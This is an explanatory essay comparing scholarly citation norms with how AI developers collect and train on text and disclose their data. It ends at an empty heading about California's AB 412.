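# Credit and Payment for the Sources Behind AI Models: Scholarly Citation Compared with AI Training

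## What do attribution, copyright and model training mean?

Attribution means naming the person or work that words, ideas or data came from. Scholars do this mainly through citation, which names an earlier work that a text draws on or discusses. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect billions of web pages, books and articles as training data. A training program uses this data to set the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The developers mostly do not name, ask or pay the people who wrote the material. Copyright, the legal right to control the copying of an expression, is relevant to collecting this material, but it does not restrict the use of ideas.

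An invented example helps to distinguish attribution, copyright and model training. About thirty years ago, a small regional journal published an article about a fishing village whose families drew lots each spring for the best fishing grounds. Other historians had explained the lottery as a religious custom. The article proposed that it worked as insurance, because no family could be stuck with a poor ground for long. Hardly anyone read it. Much later, a scholar used the insurance explanation in a book and cited the article. At about the same time, a crawler, a program that downloads web pages automatically, copied the article from the journal's website, and it ended up in a language model's training data. A user now asks the model why a village would share out fishing grounds by lot. The model gives the insurance explanation without naming the historian who proposed it.

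### Four things a source may be owed

People who use the article might owe its author or owner four separate things: credit by name, a request for permission, payment, and a reference that readers can use to find and check the article. The scholar who cited it gave the credit and the reference, but did not ask for permission and, having read a library copy, did not pay.

A writer can credit a source by name without telling readers where to find it. Todd Carpenter, who directs the National Information Standards Organization, illustrated this on the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen in June 2026. He opened by crediting Isaac Newton with the remark about standing on the shoulders of giants, then pointed out that readers could not check this from the opening paragraph, which also paraphrased Newton rather than quoting him. The original words are in a 1675 letter to Robert Hooke, and a formal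 reference gives the volume and page of the 1959 edition of Newton's correspondence. Similarly, a radio guest who mentions only the name of the historian of the fishing village credits the historian without giving listeners a reference to check.

An answer can also point to a source without naming its author, for instance by giving only a link to the journal's PDF. *Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026), a brief from Creative Commons, the organisation behind the best-known open licences, explains why a developer may be unable to provide much more. Someone who trains on public web data may know only the address a file came from, and a single page can hold one person's text, another's comments and a third party's images. A published list of addresses would record provenance, the history of where a text came from, without naming any author.

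Permission can also be given without credit or payment. The journal's publisher might let a developer use its whole archive for free without requiring credit, and the author might never hear of it. Some laws grant a statutory licence, which lets people use works without asking if they pay a set fee. Under such a law, the author could receive a small sum every year for uses that nobody had asked permission for and no reader could see.

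Naming the author mostly benefits the author, while a trail back to the source is mostly useful to readers. Carpenter's other example is Einstein's 1905 paper, which people regularly cite as the source of E=mc², although the formula does not appear there. They name the right person, so a reader finds the mistake only by following the citation to the paper.

### Plagiarism and copyright infringement

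The US Department of Health and Human Services sets rules for the health research it funds in *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024). The resulting entry in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Plagiarism*, defines the term as "appropriation of another person's ideas, processes, results, or words, without giving appropriate credit". The definition excludes stock phrases that describe a common method and disputes over credit between former collaborators.

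Copyright can protect only the expression of an idea or fact, according to the Ninth Circuit's *17.4 Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*, a model jury instruction from a US federal appeals court. Names and addresses in a telephone directory do not qualify, though compilations of facts generally do. In the fishing article, the sentences are expression, but anyone may repeat the fact that the families drew lots, or the insurance explanation, however original that explanation was.

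If the later scholar had reworded that explanation and left out the reference, this would have been plagiarism but not copyright infringement. Authors Alliance (2020), a group that advises writers on copyright, likewise explains that taking an idea without credit does not infringe copyright but may be plagiarism. An admirer who posts the full article on a personal website under the author's name, without asking the publisher, has plagiarised nobody but has infringed the copyright, unless an exception applies. Auburn University's *Copyright vs. Plagiarism* gives the similar example of song lyrics posted online with full credit to the singer. According to Touro Libraries, proper citation cures plagiarism, but a person who has copied too much of a protected work needs permission.

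Plagiarism and copyright infringement can also injure different parties. The palaeontologist Mike Taylor, quoted in Techdirt's *The Difference Between Plagiarism And Copyright Infringement* (2013), called plagiarism an offence against the author and copyright violation an offence against the copyright holder. The copyright holder, or rightsholder, of a journal article is often the publisher. Taylor also said that plagiarism breaches academic norms but is not illegal, which is a little too simple for research under the federal rule above, where a regulation backs the norm.

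Copyright law governs the copying of the article into the model's training set, because that copies its sentences, though defences such as fair use (which permits some copying without permission in the US) may apply. Copyright does not cover the model's answer to the user, which restated an idea in different words. Whether norms about credit apply to a machine's output is a moral question that the definitions do not settle.

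### How training works, and where names drop out

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, released in May 2025, describes how developers turn text into a model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is more useful for figures. It documents the data in far more detail than most commercial developers now do, so practice elsewhere may differ.

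Developers begin by collecting text, much of it from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion documents from that archive and ran its own crawler to gather 238 million PDFs, mostly through academic sites, without bypassing paywalls. The fishing article could have come from either source.

A program then extracts the main text of each web page. This is the first step at which the author's name can be lost, since a page may hold its byline, title and date outside that text. *CORTEX* (2026), a paper on organising web text, compares its method with four others (FineWeb, DCLM, C4 and Nemotron-CC) and marks all four as extracting no metadata, meaning they keep no separate record of such details. The name survives if it also appears in the body text. The Olmo team converted its PDFs with a tool described in *olmOCR* (2025), whose developers built its training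 examples with an instruction to remove headers and footers but keep references and footnotes. Journals often print the author and title at the top of every page, so the fishing article would probably lose these running heads but keep its opening title and all its citations of other people.

The next steps are filtering and removing duplicates. In *Olmo 3*, rules against spam, adult content, non-English text and badly formed documents cut the web collection by about 85 percent. Removing exact copies and then near-copies reduced it from 38.7 billion documents to 9.8 billion, and a further pass removed long repeated passages, keeping at least one occurrence of each. The handling of near-copies matters for credit because, when several sites carried the same text under different headers or footers, the program kept the most recently crawled copy. If a course website had reposted the fishing article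 without its byline, that version could be the one kept.

Developers also clean the documents they keep, cutting "Read more" prompts and counts of likes. The U.S. Copyright Office notes that they sometimes also cut the name of the author or owner. It cites a 2025 court filing in which Meta's lawyers wrote that Meta had removed copyright information along with other repetitive text to improve performance. Three news sites alleged that OpenAI had removed authors' names and terms of use from their articles when adding them to its training sets, according to Nieman Lab's *The Intercept charts a new legal strategy for digital publishers suing OpenAI* (2024).

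Other teams have chosen to keep more. The Olmo team screened its PDFs for private information but kept authors' names in research papers, reasoning that such papers are meant for the public. It did delete URL references, which can help trace sources. In *Institutional Books*, Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026) at Harvard object that pipelines often discard titles, footnotes and publishers' notices. They labelled much of this material in some 983,000 library volumes so that users can decide what to keep, but deleted the running headers, which become repetitive noise once page boundaries are removed.

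A tokeniser then splits the text into tokens, which are numbers that stand for words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The author's name, if it is still there, becomes a few tokens among thousands, and nothing marks them as a credit. The name can also be separated from the argument if the article is long. For most of its training, Olmo 3 processed at most 8,192 tokens at a time, fewer than many journal articles contain. A longer article has to be split into several pieces, and only one of them contains the byline.

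Next the training program adjusts the model's parameters, which is what people usually mean by training. The parameters, written θ, start out as random numbers. For a text made up of tokens x₁, x₂, …, the model computes a probability P_θ(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}) for every possible token at each position, given the tokens before it. The program then changes θ slightly to raise the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities given to the tokens that actually appear. If a text says "the lottery served the village as insurance", the token for "insurance" becomes slightly more likely after the words that precede it. The main training mix in *Olmo 3* came to 5.93 trillion tokens, so an article of 10,000 tokens would make up about one part in 600 million. Every document affects the same set of parameters, and ordinary training keeps no record of which document changed which parameters.

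Even if a name survives all the earlier steps, a model may therefore still give the idea without it, because a later question can make the explanation a likely continuation without making the name one. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, observe that models process a joke about a chief executive and a biography of the same person as equivalent samples. They tried putting each document's web domain in front of its text for the first 90 percent of training. A model with 1.6 billion parameters then matched one trained the standard way while using 33 percent less data. Their aim was efficiency, and they did not train the model to predict the domains. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, wanted models to credit their sources. They tied facts to a persistent identifier for each document during further training,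 then taught the model to cite those identifiers in its answers. The loss of sources thus results from the usual training method, which developers can change.

In the last step, tuning, developers adjust the parameters again on much smaller, carefully chosen sets of examples so that the model follows instructions and answers in ways people prefer. These examples can influence whether an answer mentions sources at all. But if earlier steps removed the name of the fishing village's historian, tuning cannot restore it unless one of the examples contains it.

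### Parametric memory and retrieval

Parametric memory is what a model can produce from its parameters alone, without looking anything up. Some AI companies told the U.S. Copyright Office that a model holds no copy of its training data, while publishers pointed to outputs that matched their works almost word for word. The patterns a model learns in training can be abstract or highly specific. One study the Office cites found that a model had memorised at least 1 percent of its training data. A model trained on the fishing article might retain its explanation, a sentence or two of its text, or nothing recognisable.

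Retrieval means fetching documents when a user asks a question, so that the answer can draw on them and cite them. In practice, the system sends a query to a search engine and pastes text from the top results into the prompt, and the model continues from there. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026), a survey of such systems, writes the probability of an answer y to a question x as P_θ(y | x) when the model works from its parameters alone, and as P(y | x, d) when the system has fetched a document d. According to *Dynamic and Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the fetched text affects the computation of that one answer but does not become part of the parameters.

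If the system fetches the fishing article, it can link to it, and it can name the author if the page does. Retrieval alone doesn't involve asking permission or paying. A link also doesn't account for everything in an answer, because the model still draws on its parameters while the fetched text is in the prompt, a limit that Creative Commons notes for news summaries. Carpenter warned in The Scholarly Kitchen that some tools write the statement first and then search for citations to add. That search might well turn up the scholar's book, which is easier to find than a forgotten article in a regional journal, and the answer would then credit the insurance explanation to the scholar who had cited it.

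## How do scholars earn credit and income from their work?

Scholars usually publish their findings without being paid for them, and the customs of their field require anyone who uses a finding to name the person who published it. Universities and funders consider this recognition when they hire, promote and award grants. Scholars therefore earn most of their income as salary, which citations help them get indirectly.

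### Giving a finding away

The sociologist Robert Merton described the rules of this exchange in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942). One of his four norms was "communism", by which he meant that scientific results belong to the whole community, because scientists build on what earlier scientists found. A discoverer cannot decide who may use a result and keeps only a claim to recognition and esteem. Boyle's law bears Boyle's name, but neither he nor his heirs could charge anyone for applying it. Secrecy also violates the norm. Merton's example was Henry Cavendish, who kept important discoveries to himself. Aldous Huxley admired Cavendish's genius but thought him selfish.

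Merton returned to the subject in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), where he pointed out that scientists make a finding their own by giving it away, because nobody else can recognise it as theirs until they publish it. He compared recognition to a currency with large and small denominations. A few scientists, such as Newton and Darwin, have an era named after them. Others win a Nobel Prize or have a constant or theorem named after them. The most common form of recognition is the citation, in which a colleague acknowledges using the work. In Merton's account, the other external rewards of science, including money, promotion and access to equipment, derive from recognition by peers.

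Warren Hagstrom, another sociologist, described science in 1965 as an exchange of social recognition for information, in a line quoted in The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Stick and the Carrot* (2010). On this view papers are gifts. A scientist gives a manuscript to a journal, sometimes paying the journal to take it, and colleagues who cite the paper acknowledge the gift and confirm the giver's standing as a scientist. Treating papers as gifts rather than property explains why scientists cannot bill colleagues for using their work, and why colleagues who use it without acknowledgment have behaved badly.

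Economists later asked why such a system should work. Using a finding does not use it up, so charging for each use would shut out people who could use it without depriving anyone else. But if findings are free, scholars need some other reason to produce and share them. In *Toward a new economics of science* (1994), Partha Dasgupta and Paul David looked for that reason in the reputation-based rewards of science. The rule of priority, which is central to these rewards, gives credit for a discovery to whoever announces it first. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996), drawing on this work, explain that the rule therefore gives scientists an incentive to disclose their findings. David, in *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"*, adds that quick disclosure lets others discard unreliable findings early and combine the sound ones with what they already know.

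Because credit goes to whoever is first, someone who reaches the same result a month late may get none for years of work, and few people could live with that risk without a regular salary. Competition also rewards secrecy until publication. Merton suggested that the pressure to be first sometimes led scientists to hoard their own data while using other people's, or to fail to mention predecessors whose work they had drawn on.

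### From citations to posts, grants and pay

Nobody could count a scientist's citations systematically until November 1963, when Eugene Garfield's Institute for Scientific Information published the first Science Citation Index, which listed the citations in 613 science journals from 1961. In *Measuring Science*, Hager, Schwarz and Waldinger (2024) used the gaps in this index as a natural experiment. The index omitted 1962 and 1963 for technical reasons, and its selection of journals was somewhat arbitrary. A 1961 citation in *Nature* therefore appeared in a scientist's total but a 1962 one did not, although modern databases record both. If departments had judged scientists only on the influence of their work, the citations in the index and those missing from it should have predicted careers about equally well.

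Visible citations predicted career outcomes much better than invisible ones did. Scientists whose visible count was 10 percentiles higher worked, on average, in departments ranked 2.5 percentiles higher in 1969, compared with 0.6 percentiles for invisible citations. A visible count 10 percentiles higher also made a grant from the US National Science Foundation 19 percent more likely and raised the chance of promotion to full professor by 4.1 percentage points. Invisible citations had no effect on promotion.

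The difference might have arisen because the visible citations came from better journals or more recent years. To test this, Hager and colleagues compared citations from the same journals in covered and skipped years, and citations from the same year in covered and uncovered journals. The difference remained in both comparisons. Their results concern American science in the 1960s, when the counts were new, and the effect may be larger or smaller now that anyone can look up citation totals. A citation in a book, like the one the historian of the fishing village received, would not have entered the index.

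Several economists have tried to estimate how much a citation is worth in salary. Diamond (1986), in *What is a Citation Worth?*, compared studies of scientists' salaries and found that a first citation was associated with $50 to $1,300 more in pay, in 1984 dollars, which are worth roughly three times as much today. The amount varies considerably by field. In Diamond's own data, a first citation was worth $397 to a mathematician and $97 to a physicist, probably because mathematicians publish and cite less, so citations are scarcer. Further citations were worth less than the first.

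The top of Diamond's range is weakly supported. It comes from one economics department with 21 observations, and the same equation implies that one more citation would lower the pay of a professor who already has 100 by $4,470. Diamond attributed such results to the form of the equation. Garfield (1988) reprinted the article in *Can Researchers Bank on Citation Analysis?* and warned against treating its estimates as fixed prices for citations. Garfield sold the index and had reason to promote it, but he saw no good evidence that citations cause raises in any simple way. They may instead reflect abilities that universities pay for, such as supervising students and judging other people's work.

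In a 2015 review, the labour economist Daniel Hamermesh collected ten American studies of economists' pay. In the studies that can be compared directly, economists with 10 percent more citations had salaries 0.1 to 1.4 percent higher. For an economist with 200 citations and a salary of $150,000, 20 more citations would mean an extra $150 to $2,100 a year, or about $8 to $105 per citation. One study followed the same professors over time and still found an increase of 0.5 percent, so lasting differences in ability do not fully explain the link. All ten studies cover public universities, because private ones do not publish salaries.

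Gibson, Anderson and Tressler (2015), in *Citations or Journal Quality*, found a much weaker link between citations and salary. They matched the 2010 salaries of 167 tenured economists at the University of California with their 5,500 articles and the 140,000 citations to those articles, and ranked the journals in nine ways. The salary difference associated with a typical difference in quality-adjusted journal output was seven times as large as that associated with a typical difference in citations. According to the abstract of the published version (2017), the effect of citations in top-ranked departments is less than a tenth of the effect of journals.

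How departments review pay fits this finding. In a survey that Hamermesh describes, 35 of 43 departments did not collect citation figures for annual pay reviews. He thinks citations may raise pay indirectly, by building a reputation that brings job offers. The disagreement may not matter much to a scholar deciding whether to publish, since acceptance by a respected journal is also recognition from peers. But because of it, nobody can reliably estimate how much money a single citation is worth.

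### Income from publishing itself

Scholars usually earn no money from articles. Todd Carpenter noted in The Scholarly Kitchen in 2024 that journals have traditionally taken over authors' rights without payment, and that under open access, where articles are free to read, authors increasingly pay the journal. Books bring royalties, typically 5 to 15 percent, but most monographs (specialist books on a single subject) might sell only a few hundred copies. An author who sells 300 copies at $90 with a 10 percent royalty earns $2,700. A widely used textbook can earn far more, and some authors now also receive a share of what AI developers pay publishers for licences.

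Photocopying provides another small income. Universities, schools and businesses buy licences to copy from books and journals, and collecting societies share out the fees. Britain's Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society pays writers directly, including academics who register their journal articles. In the United States the Copyright Clearance Center pays rightsholders, so the fee for an article usually goes to its publisher. These fees are for copying pages, so authors earn nothing from them when others use their ideas without copying the text.

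Some scholars work without direct payment on principle. The founders of the open access movement wrote in their Budapest declaration that copyright in research should protect only the integrity of authors' work and their right to proper acknowledgement and citation. This is easier to accept with a university salary. Carpenter pointed out in reply to a reader that writers without a full-time post care more about what their writing pays. Citations can't lead to promotion for an independent historian, who has no university post.

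### What scholars must cite and what they may leave out

Merton observed in 1942 that nobody had codified the norms of science, and he inferred them from what scientists praised and condemned. Learned societies now have written codes, though much still depends on judgement. Hughes, Bentz and Prato (2023), in *Citation Ethics in Publishing*, wrote for the American Astronomical Society that detailed guidance on citation would take longer to develop because the subject is complex and the guidance must allow for new situations.

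Scholars' main duty is to credit the ideas, methods and results they borrow, as well as the words. This duty underlies the US federal definition of plagiarism. It applies even when the citing author disagrees with the source. In Merton's account, citing a claim gives it recognition whether the author accepts or expressly rejects it.

Common knowledge is the best-known exception to the rule that writers must cite their sources. Writers need no reference for a fact that informed readers already know and would not dispute, such as the date of a famous battle or the role of DNA in heredity. What counts as common knowledge depends on the audience, so a statement that needs no source in a journal of fisheries history may need one in a magazine. The exception covers only the fact and not its wording, so someone who copies a textbook's sentence about DNA still has to mark it as a quotation.

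An idea, method or finding can also become so well known in a field that scholars stop naming its source, which Merton called "obliteration by incorporation". He thought that in many of these cases the scholar still gets credit, because colleagues recognise the unstated source. This works well for Darwin, whom biologists remember without a footnote, but badly for the author of a little-known article. If the insurance explanation of the fishing lottery reached every textbook, some would give it without a source, others would credit the scholar whose book made it popular, and few readers would notice that the historian's name was missing.

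### How faithfully scholars cite

In *Quantitative Measures of Communication in Science* (1986), M. H. MacRoberts and Barbara MacRoberts tested how completely scholars cite their influences. In each of 15 papers on the history of genetics, they identified the earlier works whose influence they could see in the text and checked which ones the paper cited. Citing all of these influences would have taken about 719 references. The papers contained 216, or 30 percent, and individual papers ranged from 0 to 64 percent.

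The shortfall is striking, but it comes from 15 papers in one field, and two people decided what counted as an influence. Two other readers might have listed fewer works. Some of the missing works had probably become common knowledge, which authors may leave uncited. The figure therefore shows that a reference list is a poor record of what shaped a paper, but it doesn't show how often authors broke a rule.

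Scholars also cite works that they may not have read. *Read Before You Cite!* (2003), by Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury, uses misprints in citations to estimate how often this happens. An author who looks up the original and mistypes the page number will usually produce a new misprint, while an author who copies the reference from someone else's list will repeat any misprint already in it. Among some 4,300 citations of one famous paper, they found 196 misprints, of which only 45 (about 23 percent) were distinct. They concluded that only around a fifth of citing authors had read the original.

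The misprints are good evidence that authors copy references, but weaker evidence that they haven't read the papers they cite. A physicist can study a paper closely and then copy its page number from a colleague's bibliography to save time. A famous paper is also an unusual case, since people often learn its contents from textbooks.

Bruton, Macchione and colleagues surveyed 257 researchers for *Citation Ethics* (2024). All were based in the United States and held federal funding, according to *Citation Ethics* (2022), an earlier poster on the survey. Respondents reported which citation norms they endorsed and how well they and their peers followed them. They admitted to falling short of their own norms, but thought their peers fell much further short. These two accounts can hardly both be right on average, because the respondents are one another's peers. Some probably overrated their own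 conduct or judged their colleagues by a few memorable offenders. Academic discipline made no significant difference, and more experienced researchers did not always cite better.

Because citations help decide careers, some people try to manufacture them. Basaraba (2026), in *Moving Citational Justice from the Print Age into the Artificial Intelligence Age*, lists editors and reviewers who demand citations to their own journals or work, groups that agree to cite one another, and authors who pad their lists with prestigious but irrelevant articles. Gibson and colleagues mention a survey of researchers in economics, sociology, psychology and business that identified 175 journals whose editors pressed authors for citations. They also describe an economics journal that rose to third in a 2010 ranking with 60 percent of its citations coming from five journals at one university. In the *Journal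 of Finance*, the median number of articles cited per paper rose from 13 in 1980 to 44 in 2010. Gibson and colleagues attribute this growth to the focus on citation counts, although by 2010 there was also more to cite and it was easier to find.

### Who gets more or less than their share

Merton used the term "Matthew effect" for the tendency of famous scientists to get too much credit and unknown ones too little, after the line in Matthew's gospel about giving more to those who already have. His evidence in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) came largely from Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who told her that colleagues gave them too much of the credit for joint work. Merton trusted their word more than complaints from the people who lost out, because the laureates gained from the effect.

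He later added an example with citation counts. Richard Lewontin and Jack Hubby published two papers back to back in 1966, one on a method and one on its results, and took turns as first author. By 1985 other scientists had cited the method paper, with Hubby first, about 310 times and the results paper, with Lewontin first, about 525 times. The two men attributed the difference to Lewontin being better known. They may well be right, but population geneticists might have cited the results paper more often whoever was first author.

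Merton's own 1968 article was another example. He wrote in 1973 that he had drawn on Zuckerman's study so heavily that the article should clearly have carried both their names. Rossiter (1993), in *The Matthew Matilda Effect in Science*, gathered historical and contemporary cases of women scientists who had lost credit for their work, and proposed the name "Matilda effect" after the American suffragist Matilda J. Gage. Such cases show that women scientists repeatedly lost credit, but not how often, and attempts to measure the rate have had mixed results.

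Hamermesh compared citations to women and men in 30 leading American economics departments. Among more senior economists with the same experience and in departments of similar rank, women had an estimated 353 fewer citations to their five most-cited works, but the margin of error was larger than the gap. Among junior economists, there was almost no difference. His sample includes only people who already had a post in a top department, so it may leave out women whose careers had suffered from a lack of credit.

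According to Basaraba, Christen Smith and Dominique Garrett-Scott found that Black women received 0.87 percent of citations in five high-impact American anthropology journals, a share they considered too low. This share depends partly on how many Black women hold posts and publish in the field, so it cannot by itself distinguish neglect by citing authors from the effects of earlier exclusion from the field. Smith had started a campaign called Cite Black Women in 2017, after hearing another scholar paraphrase her work at a conference without naming her.

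Prestige can also affect how people read. In a 2022 study that Basaraba describes, researchers tended to find highly cited papers early in their work and read them closely, and to find less cited papers later and read them more superficially. An author who starts with few citations is therefore likely to get fewer careful readers. *Citation bias, diversity, and ethics* (2022) discusses one proposed remedy, a statement in each paper about the diversity of the authors it cites. Bruton and colleagues found little support among their respondents for deliberately citing people from underrepresented groups as a matter of social justice.

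### What citation does well

Despite these faults, citation gives scholars a reason to publish. In the seventeenth century, many natural philosophers kept their results secret. Merton recounts that Henry Oldenburg, who edited the journal of the Royal Society in London, persuaded them to disclose their work in exchange for publicly guaranteed credit. Other things encouraged openness too, so historians cannot be sure how much difference Oldenburg made. Still, anyone today can build on a published result without negotiating with its author, and such reuse would be hard to arrange if every use needed a contract.

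Citation counts can also bring scientists to the attention of departments that would otherwise overlook them. Hager and colleagues found that visible citations helped scientists move up only to departments that were far away or had not cited them before. Highly cited scientists in lower-ranked departments gained most, and these "hidden stars" were more likely than others to be women and to have studied at weaker universities. The same counts also brought more grants and promotions to scientists who already had many citations, and did little for those with few.

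Above all, references are public, so people can check them and argue about them. A reader who doubts a claim can look up its source, even if most readers never do. Lewontin and Hubby could measure how unevenly colleagues had credited them, and the MacRobertses could compare a paper's text with its reference list. The historian of the fishing village may have only one citation and probably got no promotion from it, but anyone who reads the later scholar's book can learn from its notes who first explained the lottery as insurance.

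## Where does AI training depart from scholarly practice?

In the fishing-village example, the scholar and the AI developer both obtained the article without asking the historian who wrote it, and neither paid for the idea in it. But the scholar named the historian in a note that any reader can follow, while the developer left no public sign of having used the article.

| Point of comparison | Scholarly citation | AI training | Do they agree? |
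|---|---|---|---|
| Who is named | Authors whose work the text uses or discusses, though many go unmentioned | Almost no authors; developers name a few large datasets | No |
| What triggers the duty | Using someone's idea, method, result or words | Releasing a model, which in the EU and California requires a summary of its data | No |
| Lawful access | Usually a library, subscription or free copy; sometimes a pirated one | Mostly open web pages; also licensed, purchased and pirated copies | Partly |
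| Permission | Not needed to read a work or use its ideas | Rarely sought for web pages; sometimes bought for books and archives | Mostly |
| Payment for ideas | None | None | Yes |
| Who gains | The cited author, the citing author and readers | The developer and its users | No |
| Whether a reader can check | Yes, from the references | Only if the developer publishes its data | No |
| Sanction | Retraction, discipline or loss of funding, unevenly applied | Lawsuits over copying and fines over missing summaries, but usually nothing for an uncredited idea | No |

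A scholar can read the library's copy of an article, but a developer has to make a new copy of the whole article before training can start. The objection that developers don't ask permission or pay is therefore stronger when it concerns copying than when it concerns the use of ideas, because scholars may also use ideas without permission or payment, and anyone who objects only to developers doing so has to explain the difference.

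Scholars must cite a source when they use it in a particular text, so they can go through a draft and check where each claim came from. AI training has no equivalent step, because every document adjusts the same parameters. A full list of training documents would run to billions of items, most of them irrelevant to any one answer. Scholars do not list everything that influenced them either, as the MacRobertses found, but a colleague who knows the field can compare a paper with its references and complain about an omission. With most commercial models, only the developer could attempt that comparison.

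A scholar who cites a historian's article adds one line, and the historian can show the citation to a hiring committee. The historian gets nothing comparable when a model is trained on the article, because no index counts that use and no reader follows it back to the journal. Universities and journals hear plagiarism complaints against scholars, but none hears complaints that a model restated an idea without naming its author.

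### What the training data contains

Outsiders know the contents of training data in detail for only a few models. The Olmo team released its data, so someone with the right skills could search it for the fishing article. Harvard also released the library volumes in Institutional Books. For the big commercial models, much of the best evidence comes from lawsuits.

*AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), a California Senate Judiciary Committee staff analysis of a bill on training data, summarises court findings that Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites in 2021 and 2022, then switched in 2024 to buying millions of print books, many second-hand, which it cut up and scanned. Ben Mann, an Anthropic cofounder, downloaded Books3, a collection of pirated books, in early 2021, according to a passage of the ruling that the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Anthropic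 wins a major fair use victory for AI*.

Anthropic took seven million copies of books, but the judge found that it had kept some only for possible later use, not for training. When the company settled the case, it said it had not used the pirated copies covered by the settlement to train its commercially released models, according to a *Washington Post* report that Willison quotes. The court record therefore proves that Anthropic acquired the books, but it is weaker evidence about which of them shaped the models people use.

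Scholars are rarely refused permission to use a source, but Meta and the legal start-up Ross Intelligence both asked for permission to use material and then went ahead without it. Meta tried to license books from several publishers and found this harder than expected. With the approval of its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, it then turned to shadow libraries, online collections of pirated books and articles, for text to train its Llama models. Ross asked to license material from the research service Westlaw, which refused. Ross then bought legal memos that another company had built from Westlaw's summaries of court rulings.

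Scholars use shadow libraries too, and readers can't tell from a footnote whether its author read a library copy or a pirated one. Scholars and AI developers therefore differ less in how they obtain books than the court cases suggest, although AI developers have downloaded far more of them, seven million in one case.

Less is known about journal articles behind paywalls. OpenAI and Anthropic state that their own crawlers do not bypass paywalls, but both companies train on Common Crawl. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) cites a 2025 report in *The Atlantic* that this archive ignored paywalls. A subscription article could therefore reach a model through the archive even if the developer's own crawler never visited the publisher's site. Neither company has given a figure for the journal articles in its data.

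### What developers disclose in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and older models have until August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. Developers must list the large public datasets they used and describe their other sources, such as licensed archives and users' chats. They must also name the top 10 percent of scraped web domains, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. Small companies need only name the top 5 percent or the top 1,000.

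The Commission did not ask for a list of individual works, because the Act requires only a summary. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular site. A developer that fails to publish an adequate summary risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and names one dataset, Common Crawl. In the form's field for the most relevant domains, OpenAI gives types of site, beginning with "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories". It ticks "Other" instead of yes or no on whether it has licensed data commercially, explaining that its partnerships may include rights to display content or access to non-public archives.

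Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is similar. Anthropic names Common Crawl, mentions specialised datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face, and confirms that it has commercial licences. It describes the websites it crawled only by type, such as technical documentation, document-sharing sites and maths sites. It says some data comes from "acquired physical texts", presumably scanned print books, but gives no titles.

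The historian of the fishing village could learn from OpenAI's summary that academic sites were an important source, but not whether the regional journal was among them. Even a full list of the top domains might not show whether the journal was used, because the Commission ranks sites by how much content was taken from them, and a small journal's website could easily rank too low to be listed.

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, has tracked these summaries from the start. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out 242 checks for grading them. Some checks measure transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct), and others measure usefulness (whether people can find, understand and act on the document). By 12 January 2026 the researchers had found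 only five summaries to test, none from a major developer.

Many more appeared around 2 August 2026, when the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules. In its review that month, the AI Accountability Lab found that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, and most of those using Common Crawl had not said which edition they used. The archive publishes new editions at intervals, so a publisher who knew the edition could check whether it contained the journal's site. Even then, the publisher would know only that the text had been available, because the developer's filters might have removed it.

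The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running list, now covers 80 summaries and grades 64 of them. It also names 46 models that the lab thinks should have a summary but for which it found none. OpenAI's and Anthropic's graded summaries all received D+ for usefulness. For transparency, OpenAI's all received C+ and Anthropic's received C or C+. The best grades went to smaller developers, including the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, so a developer can fill in the form well if it chooses to.

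These are one group's judgements, and some depend on how it reads the law. For example, the group counts GPT-5.6 Sol as missing a summary, although OpenAI might reasonably treat Sol as a variant of GPT-5.6 Luna, which has one. The lack of named websites is harder to excuse, because the Commission's notice specifies which domains to list. Developers could respond that the same notice calls this a summary list in "narrative form", but the AI Office has not said publicly whether it accepts that argument. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August.

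### What California requires

California's disclosure law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics the law covers, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the data is copyrighted, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and when the developer collected it. The law contains no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair competition.

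OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in a few short paragraphs. OpenAI says that it began collecting data in about 2018 and that its datasets contain trillions of tokens and include "data that may be protected by copyright". The summary names no dataset, not even Common Crawl, which OpenAI does name in Europe. The law firm Goodwin (2026) thought that many developers had been waiting for OpenAI and Anthropic to publish their disclosures and would probably model their own on them. If so, brief summaries may become the norm unless California objects.

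Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop California from enforcing its AI training-transparency law. The company argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, and that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. A federal judge refused to block the law in March 2026, finding that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). An appeals court heard the case on 18 November, and one of its judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in force.

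### AB 412 and the right to ask

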